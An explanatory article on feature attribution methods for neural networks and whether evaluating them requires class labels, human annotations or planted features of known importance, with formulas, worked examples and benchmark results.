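# Whether feature attribution methods require labelled ground truth

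## What attribution methods compute and where labels can enter

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into numbers, such as a score for each kind of object it can recognise. It may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a particular photograph scored highly for "cow". Feature attribution methods partly explain such results by taking a trained model and one input and returning an attribution, which is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to a chosen output of the model. A feature may be a pixel, a word or a column in a table. For images, people usually draw the scores over the picture as a heat map. A retina specialist can use such a map to see which spots in an eye scan drove a network's grade for diabetic eye disease.

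Researchers disagree about how much labelled data feature attribution methods need, partly because they use "ground truth" to mean several things.

### The target output and the baseline

Every attribution explains a single number, called the target output. An image classifier may produce a thousand numbers for each picture, one per class, so someone must choose one of them, or a combination, before features can be scored. The target is usually a class score, but it can also be a loss, which measures the model's error, or a similarity between two inputs.

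Most methods also need a baseline, a neutral input or replacement value that represents a feature's absence. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) justify this by noting that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They use an all-black image as the baseline for object recognition. For text, they replace the numbers that represent each word with zeros.

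### Methods that use gradients

The oldest of the methods described here is the plain gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, score each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score S with respect to that pixel:

scoreᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Near the given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the class score a lot. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each signed derivative by the feature's value.

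A derivative describes the model at one point, and this can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the plain gradient gives x no importance, although x is the only reason that the output is 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, collects the derivatives along the whole straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

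IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the target output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program averages the gradient at between 20 and 300 points on the line. The scores add up to the difference between F at the input and F at the baseline.

The model f = x₁·x₂ has an output of 6 at the input (2, 3). Integrated gradients, with (0, 0) as the baseline, averages each derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which grows from 0 to 3 along this line and averages 1.5. Multiplying this by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives a score of 3. For x₂, the average derivative is 1 and the change is 3, so the score is also 3, and the two scores sum to the output. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the input, which is (3, 2). It gives each feature a score of 6, so the scores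 sum to 12, twice the output.

The attributions depend on the baseline as well as the formula. With (2, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 6 to x₂, because only x₂ now differs from its baseline value. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the same product at (1, 1) and treats both kinds of answer as valid, because each compares the input with a different baseline.

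Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids A¹, A² and so on. Each grid records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place in the picture. With y as the target output and Z as the number of cells in a grid, the calculation is:

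wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  and  map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

The weight wₖ is the average effect of pattern k on the target. The map is the sum of the grids, each multiplied by its weight. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, which keeps only the places that count in favour of the target. The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells for the older networks in the paper, which software then stretches over the image.

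### Methods that change the input and watch the output

LIME, SHAP and RISE can work without gradients. They hide parts of the input, rerun the model and infer importance from how the output changes, so they also work on models whose internals are inaccessible.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model g to the complicated model f in the neighbourhood of one input. It looks for the g that minimises:

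Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Each z is a copy of the input with some words or patches of pixels missing, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts remain. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises explanations with too many parts. The coefficients of g are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues call f(z) a "label" for the simple model. The term can be confusing, because this label is the complicated model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

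Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. With M features, and v(S) for the output that one would expect from knowing only the features in the set S, the score of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

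The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. This is equivalent to adding the features one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in expected output, and averaging each feature's credit over all possible orders. With no features known, the expected output is the model's average prediction. Because the number of sets doubles with each additional feature, Lundberg and Lee also offer Kernel SHAP, which estimates the scores with a LIME-style weighted regression. SHAP needs a set of inputs to average over when computing the expectation in v(S), but those inputs don't need labels.

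RISE is the simplest of the three. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image x by thousands of random masks m, each of which darkens some regions, and compute:

scoreᵢ ≈ 1/(N·p) · Σₙ f(x ⊙ mₙ) · mₙ(i)

N is the number of masks, and p is the average share of the image that a mask keeps. A pixel scores highly if the target output tends to stay high on masked images that keep the pixel.

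With zero as the replacement value, the product model outputs 6 when neither feature is masked and 0 otherwise. SHAP assigns all 6 to whichever feature is added second, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 3. RISE also gives each feature 3 if each is kept half the time. If each is kept nine times in ten, both scores rise to 5.4, so RISE scores are good for ranking features but do not divide up the output.

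### A number to explain, not a correct answer

Each of these formulas requires a model, an input and a target output, and most require a baseline. None of them contains the correct answer for the input.

For example, suppose a two-class model's score is 3x₁ + x₂ for "cat" and x₂ + 2x₃ for "dog", and the input is (1, 1, 0.5). The cat score is 4 and the dog score is 2, so the model predicts cat. Gradient times input gives (3, 1, 0) for cat and (0, 1, 1) for dog. If the dataset labels this animal a dog, neither list changes. The label can only influence whether the user chooses to explain the dog score instead of the cat score.

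*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) reports that in classification, people typically explain the score of the true class when they know it, and otherwise the score of the class with the highest predicted probability. Simonyan and colleagues drew their maps for the top predicted class. Selvaraju and colleagues produced separate maps for the cat and the dog in a single photograph. Sometimes it is useful to explain the score of an incorrect class. When a standard classifier detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, Petsiuk and colleagues explained the "cow" score and traced the mistake to the one black sheep in the flock.

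*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for attribution, shows a true label, a predicted label and an attribution label for each film review. For "It was a horrible movie", the true and predicted labels are both negative, but the attribution label is positive, so the scores explain a class that is neither correct nor predicted. The library also handles models that predict a quantity, such as a house price, rather than a class.

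### Where labels enter

Most classifiers are trained on labelled examples, so in one sense labels are involved from the start. Simonyan and colleagues say their maps need no annotation beyond those training labels. After training, labels can enter at five points.

The first is the choice of target output, where, as in the cat and dog model, a label is a convenience.

An attribution method may need labels if it explains the model's loss instead of its output. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 methods by the quantity each one tracks as features are removed. Most track the model's prediction, but LossSHAP and CXPlain track the prediction's error against the true label, to find out whether a feature made the prediction more or less correct. SAGE and permutation tests average such an error over a whole dataset, so they need labels for all of it. A wrong label can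 change the attributions. For example, if softmax converts the cat and dog scores into probabilities and the target is the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the true class's probability), gradient times input gives roughly (2.6, 0, −0.9) when the label is dog and (−0.4, 0, 0.1) when it is cat. Feature x₁ is therefore the main source of error under the dog label but reduces the error under the cat label. *Explaining by Removing* also lists methods whose loss needs no label, such as L2X and Shapley Effects, which measure the gap between the model's output on part of the input and its output on the whole.

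Some methods train a second model to produce or support the explanations, and the labels they need depend on what that model is trained to predict. L2X and REAL-X train it to reproduce the original model's predictions when features are missing, which requires no labels, while INVASE trains it to predict the true class from part of the input and so needs class labels. Petsiuk and colleagues mention other methods that learn from explanations written or drawn by people, but they doubt that the resulting explanations are faithful to the model. These human explanations also take the most work to collect of any labels.

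Labels can also enter when researchers test an attribution by deleting the features it ranks highest. If the test measures accuracy, it requires labels. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) describes the remove-and-retrain test, in which researchers delete those features from the training and validation data, retrain the model and look for a fall in performance. Tests that only track the model's own output as features are deleted need no labels.

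Finally, labels can enter when a map is compared with human annotations. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside a box that someone drew around the object. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the standard version gives each method the object's true class, so the test uses both class labels and boxes.

### Three meanings of ground truth

The phrase "ground truth" can refer to the correct class of an input, a human mark of where the evidence lies, or the known importance of a feature to the model. Here, "class label" means the correct class as a dataset records it, and "annotation" means a human mark, such as a bounding box or a highlighted phrase. These senses are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues say their method "does not require ground truth labels", meaning class labels for a task, but illustrate it with chest X-rays that carry "ground-truth bounding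 boxes", which are annotations. The two uses are consistent because they compute the maps without the boxes and use the boxes only for comparison.

Known importance is the rarest of the three. In the two-class model, the formula shows that x₃ has no effect on the cat score. A large network has no formula that a person can read, and Sarpong and Commey state that no ground-truth attribution exists to measure against. Researchers can instead use planted importance, where they build the data or the model so that they know in advance which features matter.

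A human annotation is a poor substitute for knowing which features a model uses, because the model may rely on features that a person would not mark. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A map that correctly highlighted the road would score lower when compared with a box drawn around the car. Sundararajan and colleagues found a milder case in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, where the leaf under the insect also received some of the attribution.

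Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does with the input, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person would point to. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an attribution that is faithful but implausible. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These have nothing to do with religion, but "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation was valuable because it looked wrong. A map can also be plausible without being faithful. Wang and colleagues give the example of an edge detector, which traces the outlines of objects and would draw the same map whatever the classifier did.

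When an attribution map does not match the annotation, the attribution method or the model may be at fault, and the annotation alone is not enough to tell which.

### Models that compare images with text

Some models have no list of classes and instead judge how well two inputs belong together. The best-known example is CLIP, which, Wang and colleagues report, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another part does the same for a text. Both lists have the same length, so one can treat them as arrows in the same space and compare their directions. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

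cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If an image has the embedding (3, 4) and a caption has (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A caption at (−4, 3) has a similarity of 0 with the same image. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. Cosine similarity is a single number, so it can serve as a target output. Integrated Gradients or RISE can score the image's pixels with the caption held fixed, or the caption's words with the image held fixed.

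Cosine similarity concerns one image and one text. Mutual information describes a whole population of pairs, and measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show a bear, half the captions mention one, and photograph and caption agree in 90% of pairs. Then "bear, bear" and "no bear, no bear" each have probability 0.45, and the two kinds of mismatch each have probability 0.05. If captions and photographs were unrelated, all four combinations would have probability 0.25. The sum is 0.9 · log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 · log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits. Perfect agreement would give 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a bear, and randomly shuffled captions would give 0. For embeddings, which vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum.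 The integral generally has no exact solution, and Wang and colleagues use an approximation based on cosine similarity instead.

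## The case for known answers

An attribution method returns scores for any model and input, but the heat map alone doesn't show whether they are right. Many researchers therefore trust a method only if it has been tested on cases with known answers. They get these answers from annotations or by deliberately making certain features important.

### Boxes and highlighted words

The simplest test that uses annotation is the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest point falls on the marked object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* and also count a point within 15 pixels of the object as a hit. Accuracy is the share of hits, averaged over the object categories. The test supplies the true class, so the model need not classify the photograph correctly.

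A high score may be only a little better than one obtained without any attribution. On PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, Zhang and colleagues scored 69.5% by always pointing at the centre of the image, while the plain gradient scored between 76% and 79%, depending on the network. The gap was wider on a harder subset, where the objects were small and shared the image with another category. On that subset, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and the gradient scored 57% to 61%.

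A second test compares areas. The researcher keeps the pixels whose scores exceed some multiple of the map's average, draws the tightest box around them and compares it with the annotator's box:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels square and one sits 40 pixels to the right of the other. They share 6,000 pixels and together cover 14,000, so the IoU is 0.43 and the map fails at the usual threshold of 0.5. If the shift is 30 pixels, the IoU is 0.54 and the map passes.

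A method can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Zhang and colleagues' method traces a class score back through the network's positive connections, and a contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class". The contrastive version scored highest in the pointing game, with 85.1% on PASCAL VOC for their best network. But when they drew boxes from its maps, 57.0% of the boxes failed, compared with 41.6% for the plain gradient and 38.7% for the version without the subtraction. The contrastive maps highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so they can score a hit in the pointing game and still produce boxes that are too small.

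For text, the annotations are highlighted words or sentences, called rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembles seven datasets with rationales, including film reviews, reports of clinical trials and factual claims to verify. It computes IoU on words instead of pixels, and also an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected words that the annotator marked) with recall (the share of marked words that the method selected). If a method selects ten words and the annotator marks eight, with seven in common, precision is 0.70, recall is 0.875, F1 is 0.78 and IoU is 7/11, or 0.64.

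People do not mark text identically. Agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where DeYoung and colleagues measured it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Rationales are also often incomplete, because annotators may stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer. A method can then lose points for finding good evidence that nobody marked.

These annotations often depend on class labels too. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes how workers on one set of commonsense questions had to highlight the words that justified the correct answer. When a model gets such a question wrong, the highlighted words support an answer the model did not give.

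### Medical coding

Annotation makes the most sense when people must act on the result. After a hospital stay, a professional reads the patient's record and assigns codes for each diagnosis and procedure. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, note that this can mean searching thousands of words and choosing from more than 140,000 codes. A model can suggest codes, but the professional still has to find the passage that supports each one. An attribution helps if it leads them to the right passage, and only someone who understands medical coding can judge which passage is right.

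The best earlier system learned directly from such marks. Its developers trained its attention weights, which control how much each piece of text contributes to a predicted code, to match the marked evidence. This is expensive because every coding system, and every new version of one, needs its own annotations. Edin and colleagues tried to match the quality of the system's explanations without training on marked evidence.

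They changed both the model and the attribution method. They trained the model with token masking, where a token is a word or a piece of one. They kept one trained copy of the model fixed, looked for masks that hid about 90% of the input while preserving the predictions, and trained a second copy to give the same predictions from what remained. For the attributions, they multiplied each token's attention weight by the size of its gradient times input, and called the product AttInGrad. A token scores highly only if both attention and gradient times input rate it highly.

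| Model | Attribution method | F1 | IoU | Empty explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on marked evidence | Attention | 42.2% | 46.1% | 13.5% |
| Trained on codes only | Attention | 36.6% | 39.3% | 21.1% |
| Trained on codes only, with token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9% | 44.0% | 2.8% |

The figures are averages over ten training runs. An explanation is empty when no token scores above the threshold for highlighting. The new approach scored 0.3 points below the supervised one on F1, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Most of the gain came from the attribution method, since AttInGrad reached 41.5% even without token masking.

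The study removed annotations from training but not from evaluation. Edin and colleagues used 60 annotated records to choose the threshold and 61 to test the results. The annotations were also incomplete. If a record mentioned hypertension several times, the annotator might have marked only the first mention, so a map that highlighted the second would score lower.

Even so, the annotations exposed a fault in attention, which often gave high scores to punctuation and formatting marks. These made up 32.2% of the tokens in the test records but only 5.8% of those inside the annotated evidence. Training runs in which attention favoured these tokens more strongly had lower F1 scores and did worse on a removal test, which uses no annotations. Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised the F1 of attention from 36.5% to 40.2%.

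### When a map misses the mark

A low score against annotations can come from the model as well as from the attribution. In the pointing game, Zhang and colleagues found a map for "sink" that peaked on the faucet, and a map for "skis" that peaked on the ski poles. They blamed the model, because the objects in each pair usually appear together. If they were right, the maps were marked wrong even though they faithfully showed what the model used.

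Defenders of annotation can reply that a medical coder who is sent to the wrong paragraph loses the same amount of time whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. This is a good reason to use annotations when deciding whether to deploy a particular model with a particular attribution method, but not when choosing between methods. Suppose a model recognises sinks by their faucets. If the annotations mark the whole sink, a method that highlights the faucet will score worse than one that outlines the sink, even though the outline hides the model's reliance on faucets. This problem remains when both methods are tested on the same model.

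Edin and colleagues accept this, although they rely on annotations themselves. They warn that pursuing plausible explanations can favour methods that ignore the model's actual reasoning. They recommend making attribution methods more faithful and, as a separate task, training models to rely on evidence that people would accept.

### Forcing a model to use a known feature

Planted importance avoids this ambiguity by fixing what the model uses. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need with an imaginary cancer detector. Some of its X-rays come from a general hospital and some from a cancer centre, which stamps the time in the corner of each image. Cancer is much more common in the stamped images, so a model may learn to rely on the stamp. An attribution map ought to expose this, but on real data nobody knows which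 shortcuts the model has learned, or can check whether the map shows them.

Adding a stamp on purpose is not enough, because the model might ignore it and continue to use the medical evidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore make the original evidence useless:

1. They take images from two classes and reassign the labels at random. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise receives the other one. From the original content alone, no model can now expect an accuracy above r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5, it can do no better than a coin toss.
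2. They alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image whose new label is positive.
3. They train a model on the altered images. If its accuracy on unseen images is far above the limit from the first step, it must be using the watermark.
4. They compute attributions and measure how much of the total falls in the region F that the alteration can affect:

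Attr%(F) = Σ_{i in F} |scoreᵢ| / Σ_{all i} |scoreᵢ|

If r = 0.5 and the model is almost always right, this share should be close to 100%. The region must include every place where an image of either class could be altered. For example, if positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so a map that highlights that edge is correct.

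The procedure uses class labels only to scramble them, and it requires no annotations because the program that adds the watermark records its location.

Zhou and colleagues applied the procedure to photographs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern. They blurred the photographs, changed their brightness or hue, or added noise or a watermark. They tested five methods on the 70 of 100 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. None of the methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random scores.

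The methods often detected a watermark more easily than the absence of one, so a map may mislead people about why a model gave a negative answer. As a network's accuracy rose during training, its reliance on the alteration must have risen too, but only SHAP's attributions for watermarks clearly reflected the increase. SHAP also worked better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, although people need the most help with artefacts they would not notice themselves.

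The results for text were just as uneven. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Their model was right more than 97% of the time, which was only possible by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

They also tested rationale models, in which one component selects words and another classifies the review from those words alone. These models selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were random. One type of rationale model then often selected the random articles and missed useful ones. Although the classifier received every selected word, it did not necessarily use them all.

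### Comparing two models

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a benchmark that specifies only that a feature is more important to one model than to another, not how important it is to either. Yang and Kim made 100,000 images by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

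Removing the objects from the images confirmed that the two networks used different evidence. The object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, roughly chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good attribution method should therefore give the pasted dog much more importance in the object network than in the scene network.

The first of BAM's three measures is this contrast between networks. The second uses only the scene network and counts how often a region receives less attribution when it contains a pasted object than when it contains the original scenery. For the third, Yang and Kim adjust the pixels of a dog until adding it to an image barely changes any of the network's outputs. They then count how often the region's attribution stays within 10% of its value before the dog was added.

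Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. The plain gradient rarely gave undue importance to pasted objects but showed little contrast between the networks. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, produced almost the same map for both networks, with the edges of the dog always visible. On the third measure, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave much more attribution to the dog in over 80% of images, although the dog had almost no effect on the output.

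### Features that cannot matter

Guaranteeing that a feature is irrelevant is sometimes easier than guaranteeing that it is important. An earlier test, the Grid Pointing Game, joins photographs of different classes into a grid and measures how much of the positive attribution for a class falls on the right photograph. But the network takes the whole grid as input. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one dog may raise the score for the other breed, so a map that highlights both dogs may be faithful.

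Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, remove this possibility with a test called DiFull. They pass each photograph in a two-by-two grid through the network's convolutional layers separately and give each its own classifier. The other three photographs then cannot influence the output, so any attribution they receive is an error. To make the test harder, they place a photograph of the same class as the target in the opposite corner.

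Gradient-based methods were almost perfect on DiFull, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. They had done poorly on the ordinary grid when applied to pixels, spreading attribution almost evenly over all four photographs. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in output, also did well on DiFull. RISE was erratic, because each of its random masks gives equal weight to every pixel it keeps, including those in photographs that have no effect on the output.

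Grad-CAM, which did well on BAM, highlighted both photographs of the repeated class because it gives each visual pattern a single weight for the whole image. If a dog's ear in one corner matters to the output, Grad-CAM also credits an ear in the opposite corner, even though nothing connects that ear to the output.

DiFull cannot check how a method distributes attribution within the correct photograph because, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the true importance of its pixels is unknown.

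### Setting the weights by hand

A trained network may use only some of the evidence planted in its data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose planted evidence included objects at both the centre and the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data while using only the objects at the edge. A faithful attribution map would therefore have seemed incomplete when compared with an answer key that listed all the objects. Zhou and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires attributions to stay inside the planted region but not to fill it.

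To know the answer for every pixel, Zhang, Li and colleagues designed the images and also set the network's weights by hand. Each image contains patches of several colours on a dark grey background, and the task is to name the colour that covers the most pixels. For each target colour (R, G, B), the network applies this test to a pixel with values (r, g, b):

C = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

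Each I equals 1 if the pixel's value matches the target value exactly and 0 otherwise. All three must match for C to be 1, because two matches give 2 − 2 = 0. Later layers add up the results, so the score for each colour is its number of pixels. Every coloured pixel therefore matters, and all pixels of one colour matter equally. When softmax converts the scores to probabilities, pixels of other colours lower the target colour's probability, so the correct sign of each attribution is also known.

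A method passes if its attributions match the planted answer with an F1 of at least 0.5. The results depended heavily on settings that users often leave at their defaults:

- Integrated Gradients and Occlusion passed when the baseline was the true background, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0).
- LIME passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into patches.
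- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but could not reliably tell which counted for the target colour and which counted against it.
- Grad-CAM passed when the test considered only pixels that favoured the target and used a blurred answer key to allow for its coarse maps.

This small change of baseline matters because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If the baseline is the true background, which nobody knows for a real photograph, that difference is zero for every background pixel, so none can receive attribution. A black baseline makes the difference 20, so background pixels can receive some.

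### What causes the label and what drives the model

A "known answer" can be either the set of features that produce the correct label in the world or the set that drive the model's output, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) explain in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Tests of faithfulness need the second kind. For the imaginary cancer detector, the tumour belongs to the first set and the timestamp may belong to the second. If so, a map that highlights the timestamp would correctly show what drives the model's output, but it would be useless as a guide to the disease.

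Some earlier benchmarks for tables of data used the first kind, taking the answer from the formula that generated the labels. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use one such formula themselves, in which the label is positive if:

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The sine curve flattens as its input approaches 1, so at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, a small change in x₂ alters the sum about three times as much as the same change in x₁, even though x₁ has twice the weight. The weights would therefore be a poor answer key for this input, even if the model had learned the formula perfectly.

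Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead obtain the answer by changing the input and consulting the model:

importanceⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Removing part of an ordinary photograph can create an image unlike any in the model's training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. To avoid this, the 2026 study builds on FunnyBirds, an earlier collection of artificial birds made from separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to the model. The study converts the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, then turns these into time series by following each outline and recording its distance from the centre. For tables, it lowers one feature at a time by a hundredth of that feature's range.

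This answer key contains no annotations or class labels, so it remains valid when the model is wrong. The time-series model had an F1 of only 0.63 on its classification task. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues score each attribution by its overlap with the key, where 1 is a perfect match. On silhouettes, no method exceeded 0.38. On time series, RISE led with 0.52 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.007, perhaps because it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature. On tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98, Integrated Gradients 0.64 and LIME 0.56. The researchers conclude that no method was consistently faithful.

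The gradient's success on tables is less impressive than it looks, because the answer key is very nearly the gradient itself. The key records how much the output changes when a feature is lowered by a tiny step, which is almost the definition of a derivative. The product model f = x₁·x₂ shows how this key affects other methods' scores. At the input (2, 3), small steps change the output in the ratio 3 to 2, so the key would assign 60% of the importance to x₁ and 40% to x₂. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each feature 50%, an overlap of 0.9 with the key. If the key came from setting each feature to zero, either removal would lower the output by the full 6, so the key would be 50% each and Integrated Gradients would match it exactly. Even with complete knowledge of the model, a known answer depends on a chosen definition of importance.

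### Whether constructed cases carry over

All these tests use small or artificial settings, so their results may not hold for large models trained on natural data. Zhang, Li and colleagues concede that their hand-built network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not test transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say that synthetic tests should complement, not replace, evaluations in real applications.

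Yang and Kim reply that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue similarly that a method which is unfaithful under controlled conditions may be unreliable elsewhere. This argument is persuasive about methods that fail. If a method overlooks a watermark that a model is certainly using, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtler shortcut. But passing the test doesn't show that a method is reliable, because it may still fail on a different model.

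It also assumes that the constructed case is easier, which is not always true. Grad-CAM failed DiFull when a second object of the same class was present but disconnected from the output, an arrangement that never occurs in ordinary networks. The colour detectors in AttributionLab respond to only one exact shade, which makes their gradients unusually abrupt. But some of the faults also appear in ordinary networks. When Zhang, Li and colleagues applied the same methods to a standard network trained on photographs, DeepSHAP again gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and the Integrated Gradients maps again changed with the baseline.

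A failure on a constructed case is therefore most useful as a warning about a specific weakness, such as sensitivity to the baseline or failure to account for missing features. To make the warning more relevant to a real model, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers first train similar models that are certain to use a known feature, and check that their chosen attribution method can find it. This extra training takes little compute for a classifier of bird photographs, but a lot for a model trained on as much data as CLIP.

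## The case for checking an attribution against the model itself

Annotation takes people's time, and planting features of known importance requires specially made data or networks. Many researchers consider both unnecessary. An attribution describes how a function behaves at one input, and anyone who can run the model can evaluate that function as often as they like. These researchers take "ground truth" to mean a feature's importance to the model, so they look for it in the model itself.

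### The model as the reference

In some settings, a person's judgement is the wrong standard for an attribution. US lenders that refuse credit must tell applicants the principal reasons, and official guidance requires these reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). If a model turns someone down mainly because they moved house recently, the notice must mention the move, even if an experienced loan officer would have ignored it. Annotations by loan officers would show what people find important rather than what the model used.

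Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods Without Ground Truth*, object to using either annotations or planted importance as ground truth. A test that pastes an irrelevant object into an image assumes that the network ignores the object, but a badly trained network may not. This objection is weaker against Zhou and colleagues' watermark test, which used accuracy to confirm what the network relied on.

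Class labels are also unnecessary, because the predicted class can replace the true one. Shanklin and colleagues track the score of the class that the model predicts for the original input, even as the input changes. If a model mistakes a sheep for a cow, the test follows the "cow" score throughout. Keeping the class fixed matters because a test that switched classes would record no change if removing some features changed the prediction from a confident "cow" to an equally confident "dog".

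Researchers sometimes choose to reintroduce class labels. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compare 11 attribution methods on photographs and medical images, but they use only images that the model classifies correctly, to avoid explaining near-random predictions. The benchmark therefore never tests the methods on a model's mistakes, which are often what people most want to understand.

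### Four measures from 2019

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proposed four measures that use neither annotations nor class labels. They call them objectiveness, completeness, robustness and commonness.

Objectiveness compares an attribution with Shapley values, which the researchers treat as the true importance of each pixel. Exact Shapley values are out of reach for an image, so they estimate them by sampling. They then take the set S of pixels that the method ranks highest (or lowest) and compute:

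bias = (1/|S|) · | Σ_{i in S} Aᵢ/‖A‖ − Σ_{i in S} aᵢ/‖a‖ |

Here A is the list of sampled Shapley values and a is the list of the method's scores. Dividing each list by its length, ‖A‖ or ‖a‖, removes differences of scale. If the Shapley values of three pixels are (3, 4, 0) and the method gives (4, 3, 0), both lists have length 5. With only the top-ranked pixel in S, the bias is |0.6 − 0.8|, or 0.2. Averaging over many pixels cancels much of the sampling error, which makes the measure practical to compute, but it can also cancel the method's own errors. With the two top-ranked pixels in S, the bias in this example is 0, although both scores are wrong.

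The completeness test hides the lowest-scoring pixels, which together carry 5% of the total attribution, and measures how much the network's internal features change. A large change means the map missed something the network was responding to. Robustness measures how much a map changes when part of the image is hidden, and commonness measures how closely different methods agree.

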